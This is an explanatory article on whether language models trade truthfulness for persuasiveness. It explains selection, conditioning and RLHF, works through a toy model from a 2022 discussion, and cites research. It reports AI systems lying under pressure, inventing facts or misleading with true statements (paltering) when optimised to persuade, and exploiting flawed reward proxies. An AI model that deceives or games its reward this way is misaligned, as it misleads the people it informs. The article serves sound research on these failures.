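# Trade-offs between truthfulness and persuasiveness in language models

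## What is being traded, and what a trade-off could mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's opinions, and they can also get facts wrong. A trade-off between truthfulness and persuasiveness means that a model's statements become less accurate as developers or users push it to be more persuasive. In experiments with 76,977 people, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

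Suppose someone asks a model to argue that a city should charge drivers for entering its centre. Most of the time, the model gives a dull, accurate answer with traffic counts and revenue figures. Fairly often, it gives a vivid answer about what a child breathes on the walk to school, with an invented figure for the fall in hospital admissions. About once in fifty attempts, it gives an equally vivid answer with a genuine figure. Anyone who asks for a handful of answers and keeps the most persuasive will usually keep one with an invented figure. This may only show that the model seldom writes its best answer, rather than that truth and persuasion conflict.

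### Truthfulness, honesty and persuasiveness

Truthfulness is the degree to which the factual claims in an output are true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from honesty in AI systems. By the paper's definitions, a system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with mistaken beliefs will still state falsehoods.

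Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because a checker can compare a statement with the world without settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also noted that if training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They define an AI lie without reference to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no selection for truth. The invented hospital figure comes close to being a lie in this sense once somebody picks it from many answers for its effect.

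Researchers measure truthfulness by splitting an output into checkable claims and looking them up. The resulting score is usually called accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 466,769 claims this way on a scale from 0 to 100, with the help of a language model and professional fact-checkers. They also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. Readers need both numbers to work out how many falsehoods a listener hears. If 90% of thirty claims are true, the listener hears three falsehoods, but if 80% of ten claims are true, the listener hears two.

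Some claims cannot be checked. For instance, informed people disagree about how minimum wages affect employment without any of them making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest faulting a system for overconfidence on such questions and accepting a suitably hedged statement.

Measuring honesty takes a different procedure because it requires knowing the model's belief as well as its statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first gives the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. It then asks about the same fact neutrally, three times, and takes a consistent answer as the belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. (The paper uses "accuracy" only for the match between belief and fact, which is narrower than the usage here.) Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power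 tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or earlier, but the result shows why a test of factual knowledge cannot replace a test of honesty.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure indifference to truth, which lies between the two. They correlate the probability that a model internally assigns to a statement with whether the model then asserts it, and subtract the size of that correlation from one. A score near 1 means that the model's assertions are nearly uncorrelated with its beliefs. A consistent liar scores near 0, as a consistently honest speaker does, because the liar's assertions still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse.

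Persuasiveness is how far an output moves its audience towards a given position. The most direct measure is an experiment on people. Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, let some of them talk with a model that argued for one side, and compared their later opinions with those of a control group that did not talk with it. The difference, in percentage points, is the persuasive effect.

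Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so many researchers score persuasiveness with another model, which plays the audience, acts as judge, or predicts human ratings. These automated measures do not agree well. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published measures on the same fifteen models. Among the eight that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

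Simulated audiences also differ from human ones in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people in online debates who had confirmed that a reply changed their view. New content and assertive language swayed people more, while models were swayed more by topical similarity and surface formatting and gave too little weight to emotional appeals. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored simulated listeners on how closely their belief changes over a conversation matched a person's. Ordinary prompted models scored 64 and a purpose-built simulator scored 81, compared with 80 for a human reference.

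If a measure of persuasiveness requires a model to argue for something false, it has a trade-off built into it, because a model that sticks to the truth scores low whatever its ability. In one of the nine measures that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, a model has to convince another model of a factual error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the error instead in 64% of its paragraphs, and each correction counted as a failure to persuade. When it did argue for the error, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models.

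### True claims and true conclusions

The claims in an argument can be true while its conclusion is false. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sales assistant that says a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" and leaves out the high risks. The claim is true, but the customer wrongly concludes that the fund is a safe purchase. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and a fact-checker who goes claim by claim will find no errors. People can also use false claims to support a true conclusion, as when someone cites a made-up survey to argue that smoking causes cancer.

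Evans and colleagues handle this by separating narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from broad truthfulness, which also means not misleading people with true ones. They recommend narrow truthfulness as a standard because people can specify and check it. To partly make up for what it misses, they propose that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. A system held to narrow truthfulness would have to answer these questions truthfully too.

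An experiment on the trade-off can measure the accuracy of the claims, for example by fact-checking a political conversation, or the accuracy of the conclusion, for example by recording whether a judge ends up with the right answer to a question. Requiring every claim to be accurate could leave the conclusion just as misleading, and could even push a persuader from inventing facts to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Many conclusions also have no agreed truth value. Whether a city should charge drivers depends partly on what its residents care about, so only the claims made in that debate can be marked true or false.

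### Sampling, selecting and training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) expresses the probability of a whole answer as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The base distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible answers before any selection or further training.

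In the example, let the base distribution give 68% to the dull accurate answer, 30% to the vivid inaccurate one and 2% to the vivid accurate one, and let their persuasiveness scores be 2, 7 and 8. Best-of-n selection draws n answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. If the score is persuasiveness alone, the results are these:

| Answers drawn | Returns dull, accurate | Returns vivid, inaccurate | Returns vivid, accurate | Average persuasiveness |
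|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2% | 80% | 18% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 7.9 |

Comparing one draw with ten shows a steep trade-off, since the share of accurate answers falls from 70% to 20% while persuasiveness nearly doubles. But accuracy and persuasiveness rise together between ten draws and a hundred, even though the model and the score are the same. This pattern depends on the accurate version having the higher score. If the invented version had scored 9, more draws would only have made it more likely to be selected.

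Conditional sampling, or conditioning, draws from the base distribution restricted to outputs that meet some condition, without changing their relative probabilities. If the condition is a score of at least 7, the dull answer is excluded and the vivid inaccurate and vivid accurate answers keep their ratio of 30 to 2, so about 94% of the sampled answers are inaccurate. If the condition also requires every claim to be true, only the vivid accurate answer is left.

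The simplest way to condition is rejection sampling, which means drawing complete answers and discarding those that fail. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that the average number of draws needed is one divided by the probability of passing. The one-in-fifty answer would therefore take fifty draws on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) likewise points out that accepted samples follow the right distribution but are not guaranteed to turn up soon.

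Blocking unsuitable tokens one at a time while a model writes can leave it with no good way to continue. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that no word may exceed five letters. The model writes "fixed mortg" and then cannot finish the word, because "mortgage" is too long. A filter for truth could likewise allow opening words that have no accurate continuation.

Best-of-n selection and conditioning both need a score, which often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people will rate or respond to an output. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one to predict belief change. At each turn of a conversation, they drew at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Such a score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of their real goal. Under hard optimisation, a proxy tends to stop tracking the real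 goal, which is known as Goodhart's law. Best-of-n selection is vulnerable to this because, with enough draws, the reward model will overrate some answer.

Selection leaves the model itself alone, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses. Reinforcement learning changes it. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable next time. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. KL divergence measures how differently two distributions spread their probability, and is zero when they are identical; in the usual units, conditioning on a one-in-fifty event moves the distribution by about 3.9. The training program then maximises

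average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model),

where β is a number the developer chooses. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. What each method ends up producing in the limit follows from its formula, and the answers differ from one method to another.

### Three readings

On a chart with truthfulness on the horizontal axis and persuasiveness on the vertical axis, the attainable set is all the points a given model can reach with a given method of choosing outputs and a given number of draws. A trade-off exists where the set's upper right-hand edge slopes downwards, so that more of one quality means less of the other along that edge. If the set is close to a rectangle, its upper right-hand corner has the most of both, and there is no need to choose between them. A discussion in the comments on *Trying to disambiguate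 different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022) framed the question of training versus selection in these terms.

A downward slope has at least three possible explanations. The conflict may be intrinsic: for this audience and this position, nobody could write anything that scores high on both truthfulness and persuasiveness. This is most plausible when the conclusion is false and the audience is well informed, or when the truth calls for hedging. If people respond to assertive language, as *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found, a properly cautious statement about minimum wages, however well written, may persuade less than a reckless one.

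A trade-off could also be a sampling limit: outputs exist that are both true and persuasive, but the model rarely or never produces them. Huang and colleagues use the term "coverage" for a related property, whether the base distribution puts enough probability on good answers for a search to find them. In the table, the low accuracy at ten draws is due only to a sampling limit.

The outputs may instead be well within reach, but the score has no term for truth, so the optimisation has the wrong target. If the two vivid answers tie at 8, a selector based only on persuasiveness will return the more common one. That is the invented answer, by 15 to 1, even though the accurate one would have persuaded just as well.

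One experiment could in principle tell these apart. Researchers would draw a batch of answers, have the intended audience rate their persuasiveness, and have fact-checkers rate their accuracy. They would then compare the most persuasive answer in the whole batch with the most persuasive accurate one. The gap between the two persuasiveness ratings is how much persuasiveness is lost by requiring accuracy at that batch size. If the gap is close to zero and the most persuasive answer overall is still often false, the problem is the target. If the gap is large but shrinks when the batch grows, or when a stronger model or a skilled human writer supplies the answers, the cause is a sampling limit. With the scores in the table, the gap is about 4 points for a batch of ten and 0.7 for a batch of a hundred. A gap that stays large under all these changes is evidence of an intrinsic conflict, but not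 proof, because a better writer might still narrow it.

Actual cases will often mix these causes. If the invented answer scores 9 for persuasiveness and the accurate one 8, there is an intrinsic trade-off of one point, and a selector that considers only persuasiveness will give up all accuracy to gain it. Mixed causes also make it hard to interpret experiments that change several things at once. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes the misconduct of models trained to persuade to a wrong target, a reward for belief shift that does not distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones. The remedy that improved both conduct and persuasive effect combined a better reward, explicit guidance on strategy and a stronger starting model. A stronger starting model could also help with a sampling limit, so the combined gain does not show how much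 of the original loss came from the wrong target and how much from the sampling limit.

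## A toy model in which training trades truth for persuasion and selection does not

A toy model avoids the problem of mixed causes because its makers choose every part of it. In December 2022, the researcher Sam Marks described one in the comments on Buck's post, which he had developed with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. In this model, training for persuasiveness can remove all truthfulness from the outputs, while best-of-n selection for persuasiveness makes them more truthful. The discussion that followed was largely about whether this result is evidence about language models or only restates the model's assumptions.

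### Why training might break a correlation

The post, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on people's ratings. Buck did not think RLHF was worse than other ways of getting useful work out of a model, such as careful prompting or best-of-n selection. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, replied with an argument in four steps:

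1. Human ratings are systematically wrong. Raters approve of an impressive, well-reasoned-looking fabrication much more than of "I don't know".
2. A model that has learned to predict internet text preserves some of the correlations in that text between the features raters look for and the qualities they want. For example, text that looks well reasoned is more likely to be coherent and to agree with other sources.
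3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on these correlations and breaks them in favour of the features raters look for.
4. Filtering finished outputs preserves the correlations, so an output that passes is more likely to have the qualities the raters wanted.

The argument depends on the difference between choosing among things and changing them. Suppose careful scholars tend to use more footnotes. An editor who picks the submissions with the most footnotes will get better scholarship than average, but an editor who pays authors by the footnote will mostly get more footnotes rather than better scholarship. Dalrymple called this failure "causal Goodhart", in which the proxy is correlated with the goal in the original data, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal.

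Buck accepted the claims about raters and internet text but was unsure whether training breaks the correlations and filtering keeps them. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is the base distribution with each output's probability scaled up according to its score, and he saw no reason why this should generally do more damage than best-of-n selection. He was not fully satisfied with this argument because it relied on the penalty, which Marks's model leaves out.

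### Three submodules and two scores

The model consists of three submodules, which stand for separate abilities within one language model:

- A tries to produce outputs that are both true and persuasive.
- B tries to produce true outputs and has no effect on persuasiveness.
- C tries to produce persuasive outputs and has no effect on truth.

In the city charge example, A would be skill at finding accurate figures that persuade, B a habit of listing traffic counts, and C skill at making up vivid claims.

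For each output, the submodules supply random numbers a, b and c. These come from three independent normal distributions (bell curves) with averages μA, μB and μC, all positive, and standard deviations σA, σB and σC. Three weights, α, β and γ, determine how much each submodule contributes. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output's truth score T and persuasiveness score P are then

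T = αa + βb

P = αa + γc.

The developers want T but can only measure P. The scores have no natural unit. A T of 0 means that neither A nor B contributed anything, not that every claim is false.

T and P both contain αa, so they are positively correlated whenever α is above zero. This correlation represents Dalrymple's claim that truth and the appearance of truth go together in the data.

### What selection does

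The effect of selection depends on how truthful an output is likely to be, given that its persuasiveness is some value p. The averages of the two scores are

E[T] = αμA + βμB

E[P] = αμA + γμC.

Because a, b and c are independent, the variance of P is α²σA² + γ²σC². The covariance of T and P is α²σA², since αa is the only term they share. For two jointly normal quantities, the expected value of one given the other is

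E[T | P = p] = E[T] + (covariance ÷ variance of P) × (p − E[P]).

Substituting these values, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by α²σA², gives

E[T | P = p] = αμA + βμB + (p − αμA − γμC) ÷ (1 + (γσC/ασA)²).

The slope, 1 ÷ (1 + (γσC/ασA)²), is the share of the variation in persuasiveness that comes from A. An output may be unusually persuasive because of a lucky draw from A or from C. If A accounts for half the variation, each extra point of persuasiveness comes with half a point more truthfulness on average. The slope is never negative, so choosing more persuasive outputs never lowers expected truthfulness.

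For example, suppose the three weights are equal, every standard deviation is 1, μA = μB = 1, and μC = 2, so C is better at persuading than A. A single output then averages 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truthfulness. The standard deviation of P is 0.47 and the slope is one half. The highest of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so best-of-100 raises persuasiveness by about 1.18 and truthfulness by half as much.

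| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Best of 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Best of 100 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Training on persuasiveness | 2.0 | 0 |

### What training does

Marks assumed that reinforcement learning leaves the submodules much as they are and adjusts only the weights. It then looks for the weights that make average persuasiveness, αμA + γμC, as large as possible. B contributes nothing to this sum, so its weight goes to zero. Every unit of weight moved from A to C changes the sum by μC − μA, and this amount stays the same however much weight has already moved. Training therefore has no reason to stop at a mixture:

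- If μA is greater than μC, all the weight goes to A. Average truthfulness and average persuasiveness both become μA.
- If μC is greater than μA, all the weight goes to C. Average persuasiveness becomes μC and truthfulness becomes 0.

In the numerical example, C wins. The trained model is about as persuasive as the best of 36 draws from the original, but its truthfulness is 0 instead of about 1.2. Drawing many outputs from the trained model does not restore truthfulness, because when α and β are zero, every output has T = 0.

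Stopping the training early would not avoid the trade-off here. If the weights move in the direction of steepest gain, weight first moves from B to C while A stays at one third. By the time B's weight reaches zero, persuasiveness has risen to 1.67 and truthfulness has fallen to 0.33. Weight then moves from A to C until truthfulness reaches zero.

Swapping the abilities of A and C, so that μA = 2 and μC = 1, reverses the result. Training now gives an average of 2 for both truthfulness and persuasiveness, whereas an output selected for a persuasiveness of 2 has an expected truthfulness of 1.5. Training does better on truth because it puts everything into A, while selection still draws from all three submodules. A small change in ability can be enough to reverse the result. With μC at 2, training gives a truthfulness of 0 if μA is 1.9, but 2.1 if μA is 2.1.

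Marks described the model as an elaborate version of the usual Goodhart's law argument. A developer has a fixed resource and puts all of it into whatever yields the most persuasiveness per unit, which may not be what yields the most truth.

### The cost of matching a trained model

Selection needs few draws in this example only because C is not much more persuasive than A. About one in 59 outputs from the untrained model has a persuasiveness of at least 2. If μC is 6, training gives an average persuasiveness of 6, again with no truthfulness, while untrained outputs average 2.33. An untrained output then has to be 7.8 standard deviations above average to reach 6, which happens about once in 2.7 × 10¹⁴ draws. Best-of-100 reaches only about 3.5.

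Marks pointed out this weakness himself. If developers want persuasiveness for its own sake, selection may not be able to match training, since the number of samples needed grows roughly as e to the power μC². An output that reached 6 would have an expected truthfulness of 2.5, but finding one would take too many samples to be practical.

Erik Jenner, another researcher in the discussion, raised a similar doubt about Dalrymple's argument. He wondered whether filtering seems safer only because people never filter hard enough to satisfy raters as well as a trained model does. In Marks's model, truthfulness keeps rising no matter how strong the selection is, because the relation between two normally distributed scores is linear. With other distributions, extreme selection can also break the correlation.

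Charlie Steiner gave a qualified defence of conditioning later that month in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* (2022). In the version he had in mind, developers keep all the samples, attach human ratings to the front of the texts, train a model to predict the combined text, and then prompt it with a high rating. Steiner argued that if they ask for a rating that people still regularly achieve, the outputs should exploit the raters' weaknesses less than those of a model trained to get the highest rating available. But he expected the exploitation to grow as the requested rating became more extreme, and noted that performance tends to be worse because the prediction task is harder.

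### Is the trade-off a limit on capability?

Paul Christiano, who led some of the early research on RLHF, replied that truthfulness and persuasiveness conflict in this example "because of a capability constraint of your model". The weights have to add up to 1, so the model cannot increase both qualities at once. He said conditioning does better because it involves generating many samples and picking the best.

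On a chart of truthfulness against persuasiveness, the averages that different weights can produce with the original numbers fill a triangle. Its corners are at (1, 1), with all the weight on A, (1, 0), with all of it on B, and (0, 2), with all of it on C. Along the edge from A to C, gaining a point of persuasiveness means losing a point of truthfulness. Best-of-100 lies outside the triangle, at (1.3, 2.2), so no choice of weights can reach it with single draws.

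With equal weights, the model starts inside the triangle, at (0.67, 1), rather than on that edge, because a third of the weight is on B, which adds nothing to persuasiveness. Setting α to 0.9 and γ to 0.1 would raise truthfulness to 0.9 and persuasiveness to 1.1. A reward that included truth could lead training there, but a reward for persuasiveness alone leads to C. The loss of truthfulness therefore results from both the fixed sum of the weights, which creates the downward edge, and the lack of a term for truth in the reward, which leads training to C.

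In his reply, Marks separated three limits that the example had run together:

- The architecture can represent only some distributions of outputs.
- The base model has only so much latent ability to produce true or persuasive outputs.
- The abilities compete for control, since giving more weight to one means giving less to another.

He took Christiano's point to be about the architecture, and thought the model would fail to match the result of conditioning even without the rule about the weights. Adjusting α, β and γ would never reproduce the distribution that conditioning on high persuasiveness gives, or the one that is ideal under a KL penalty, even if they could be any real numbers. In the numerical example, the ideal distribution with an average persuasiveness of 2 keeps the weights equal and improves the submodules, raising A's average from 1 to 2.5 and C's from 2 to 3.5. Its average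 truthfulness is 1.17, the same as selection gives at that level of persuasiveness. Training cannot reach this distribution because, by assumption, it can change only the weights.

This restriction on what training can represent did not worry Marks much. He expected the ideal distribution to be a strange one that a real network might not approximate well anyway. He was most uneasy about the competition for control, because he did not know how far the abilities of a real model trade off against one another. Christiano was also most uneasy about the way the example modelled latent abilities and their competition. It seemed to lead directly to the conclusion that training always trades truthfulness against persuasion while conditioning can improve both. ("Always" is too strong, since training improves both when μA exceeds μC.)

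### Changing the assumptions

To test Christiano's worry, suppose that each weight can take any value from 0 to 1, regardless of the others. Raising α or γ increases persuasiveness, so training raises both to 1. β doesn't affect the reward, so it stays at its initial value unless something else changes it. In the numerical example, β stays at one third, and the trained model has an average persuasiveness of 3 and an average truthfulness of 1.33. Both are higher than before training and higher than with best-of-100. The trade-off disappears, even though C is still twice as persuasive as A and the reward still ignores truth.

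Truthfulness could still fall if something eroded the unrewarded ability. Many developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters unless the training signal keeps them up. If decay took β to zero, truthfulness would end at μA, which is 1 in the example and still above the starting value of 0.67. It would end below the starting value only if μB were more than twice μA. Marks mentioned weight decay as one of the details the answer would depend on. (His comment attached the undetermined weight to A rather than to B, but A's weight affects the reward and B's does not.)

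Competition is softer if the squares of the weights, rather than the weights themselves, must add up to 1. Training then ends with A at half the weight of C, and truthfulness falls only partway, from 1.15 to 0.45, while persuasiveness rises from 1.73 to 2.24. So competition between abilities causes the trade-off in this example, and the complete loss of truth comes from requiring the weights themselves to add up to 1.

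The good performance of selection also depends on the assumption that b and c are independent. In real writing, careful detail may crowd out vividness, so that outputs strong on B tend to be weak on C. If the correlation between b and c is −0.5, and A has a weight of 0.2 while B and C each have 0.4, then the covariance of T and P is −0.04 and the slope is −0.2, so each point of persuasiveness gained by selection lowers truthfulness by a fifth of a point. Filtering preserves the correlations in the base distribution, as Dalrymple argued, but that includes the harmful ones. Buck made the more general point that whether training or selection does worse depends on the joint distribution of the measured score and the real goal.

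### Selecting against shifting

Jenner offered a simpler example, without submodules or a fixed sum of weights, that uses two normally distributed quantities, X and Y, with a positive but imperfect correlation. One way to get a high X is to draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, which will very probably have an unusually high Y too. Another is to change the distribution so that a typical draw has an X as high as the old 99.9th percentile. The effect on Y then depends on how the distribution changed. If only the average of X moved, Y is no higher on average than before.

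With a correlation of 0.5, the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 has an X about 3.2 standard deviations above average and a Y about 1.6 above average. Shifting the average of X alone to the 99.9th percentile puts X at 3.1 and leaves Y at 0. If the change moved Y's average by half as much as X's, Y would be at about 1.55 and selection would have almost no advantage.

Jenner thought that a network's mechanisms for truth and for high ratings might be somewhat separate, though not cleanly. Training could then strengthen only the mechanism for high ratings. Another commenter guessed, without much confidence, that training would strengthen both mechanisms, and the one for ratings only slightly more, so the result would not clearly differ from conditioning. Jenner was unsure what RLHF changes in practice.

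His example supports a weaker claim than Marks's model does. Shifting the average of X does not change Y, so truthfulness neither improves nor gets worse. Training reduces truthfulness only if persuasive outputs displace true ones, as they do when weights compete.

### When training cannot represent its target

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, treats more fully the limit on architecture that Marks set aside. The paper studies training with a KL penalty when each output either passes or fails a check. As the penalty becomes very small, the ideal result approaches the base distribution conditioned on passing, which is what rejection sampling gives. But if the network cannot represent that distribution, a small penalty pushes training towards repeating a few passing outputs.

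Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences pass. The base model produces a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The model under training chooses its last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot follow the rule in general and can pass reliably only by repeating itself. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.01, it produces 000 in 99.6% of cases. The six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 make up about 49% of the base model's passing outputs, but they have almost disappeared from the trained model's.

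The same restricted model could have come much closer to the conditioned distribution than training brought it. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the best version Dymetman found was 0.37 away from that distribution, while training with a small penalty ended about 0.67 away. If the check were for persuasiveness, training would keep the outputs the network could most easily repeat, whether or not they were true.

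Dalrymple anticipated part of this in 2022, when he objected that a trained model would lose its variety before a small KL penalty could restore the original correlations. Lawrence Chan answered that developers should then increase the penalty. In Dymetman's example, a larger penalty does preserve variety, but it also lets more outputs fail. With β at 0.5, the output is still spread over about 19 sequences.

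Christiano had left open what happens with no penalty. He thought it would depend on the details of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step, and that in practice the results seemed quite similar to conditioning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved a result in *RL's Razor* that supports this similarity. For a pass-or-fail score, and under certain regularity conditions, a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the always-passing distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof requires that the set of distributions the model can represent is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and that it includes distributions that always pass. If the model can represent every distribution, the result is again the base distribution conditioned on passing.

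This seems to conflict with Dymetman's observation that, without a penalty, the objective rewards a model that repeats one correct answer as much as one that keeps the full variety. But training can still favor one of two equally rewarded models, because it reweights outputs that the model already produces and so tends to arrive at a solution close to the starting model. In Dymetman's example no such solution exists, because the restricted model can pass every time only by giving up most of its variety.

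Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Its performance on unrelated tests hardly changed, while versions trained to imitate supplied answers lost much more. One of those tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. However, the model was rewarded for success at the task, so the training did not favour persuasive falsehoods. Persuasiveness is also a matter of degree, unlike a pass-or-fail reward. Dymetman notes that if only one output has the highest possible score, the only optimum of training without a KL penalty is to produce that output every time.

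### Do trained models behave like the toy model?

Marks pictured pretrained models as containing many abilities that could control their behavior, with training giving control to whichever scores best on the proxy. Research on mathematical reasoning has since tested parts of this picture, using correct answers as the reward instead of persuasiveness.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) describes small models that learned several styles of solution before reinforcement learning. In one run, 62% of a model's solutions were initially in the style of one dataset and 28% in the style of another, TinyGSM. The model switched to the TinyGSM style within the first pass through the training data. That style gave the most correct answers in most of the experiments, so the best-scoring style usually took over, even when it started in the minority. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the rival dataset in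 the earlier training, the rival style took over instead, although the mix of styles at the start of reinforcement learning was similar. They concluded that reinforcement learning does not always favour the best-performing style or the most common one. In Marks's formula for the trained weights, by contrast, the better-scoring ability always takes over.

A single set of weights for all prompts may also be too simple. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned two reasoning patterns went through reinforcement learning on different mixtures of two kinds of problem, each suited to one of the patterns. Each trained model used the patterns in nearly the same proportions as the problems they suited and was almost always right, because it had learned to match the pattern to the problem.

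If persuasion works in the same way, a trained model might tell the truth on topics where truth persuades best and invent facts on the others. Suppose μA is 2 and μC is 1 on half the topics, these values are reversed on the other half, and μB is 1 throughout. Training with separate weights for each topic raises average persuasiveness from 1 to 2 and average truthfulness from 0.83 to 1. But truthfulness falls to 0 on half the topics, a trade-off that an average over all topics would hide.

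The assumption that training leaves the submodules alone is also disputed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a similar and prominent view, that reinforcement learning mainly makes successful behaviour already latent in the base model more probable. One piece of evidence is that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both are allowed many attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a different pattern in a controlled setting, where reinforcement learning combined basic steps and short chains of steps into strategies that the base model did not have in finished form. These strategies never emerged reliably when earlier training had not taught the model to chain steps together.

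In the toy model, this would mean that training can raise μA itself, if the base model has the component skills for true and persuasive writing. A reward for persuasiveness might not raise μA, because it would improve C just as readily.

Marks put little weight on his model, which he called "a bit silly." He noted that it treats a network as a collection of fixed abilities, which fits poorly with the usual view of networks as flexible learners. He valued it mainly for expressing the idea that training amplifies an ability according to how much it causes high scores, whereas filtering depends only on correlation with high scores. He also doubted that it explained the failures people had observed in RLHF, because some of those failures also occur under best-of-n selection, which does no harm in his model. Buck mentioned an experiment by Gao and colleagues that supports this doubt. As the measured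 score rose, the score representing true quality changed in a similar way under reinforcement learning and best-of-n, although Chan noted that reinforcement learning had moved the model much further from its starting distribution to reach the same measured score.

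## How far selection and conditioning can be pushed

In Marks's toy model, selecting harder for persuasiveness always makes outputs more truthful on average. In experiments with real language models, harder selection on a score improves the outputs only up to a point and then makes them worse. That point depends on which outputs each method favours and on the kinds of error in the score.

### What each method produces in the limit

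Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution. Let π₀(x) be the base distribution's probability for an output x, and r(x) its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the ideal result of this training is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

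*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. For any distribution π, the training objective is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of

r(x) − β log(π(x) ÷ π₀(x)).

Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two terms combine into −β log[π(x) ÷ (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]. The product π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) is Z times π*(x), so the objective becomes

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*).

The first part is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* gives the highest possible value.

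The formula is also a Bayesian update. Suppose the rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, which leaves π* unchanged, and a judge passes each output x with probability exp(r(x)/β). The prior probability of x is π₀(x). To find the probability of x given that it passed, Bayes' rule multiplies π₀(x) by the chance that x passes and divides by the overall pass rate, Z. The result is π*. The penalty weight β sets how strict the judge is. With β at 1, an output that scores three points lower than another is about 20 times less likely to pass, but with β at 3 it is about 2.7 times less likely.

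Korbak and colleagues valued this view because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer can choose a bad target or fail to reach a good one.

Conditioning on a threshold is the same update with a judge who passes every output that reaches the threshold and rejects the rest. If a fraction w of base outputs reach it, conditioning multiplies the probability of each by 1/w. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence from the base distribution is then log(1/w).

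If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns an output x with probability F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores lower. This is the chance that all n draws score no higher than x, minus the chance that they all score lower.

The city charge example had a dull accurate answer (68%, score 2), a vivid inaccurate one (30%, score 7) and a vivid accurate one (2%, score 8). The three methods turn it into these distributions:

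| Method | Dull, accurate | Vivid, inaccurate | Vivid, accurate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 1 | 1% | 84% | 15% | 1.11 |
| Best of 10 | 2% | 80% | 18% | 1.11 |
| Score of at least 7 | 0% | 94% | 6% | 1.14 |
| Training, β = 0.2 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 3.36 |
| Best of 100 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 3.16 |
| Score of at least 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.91 |

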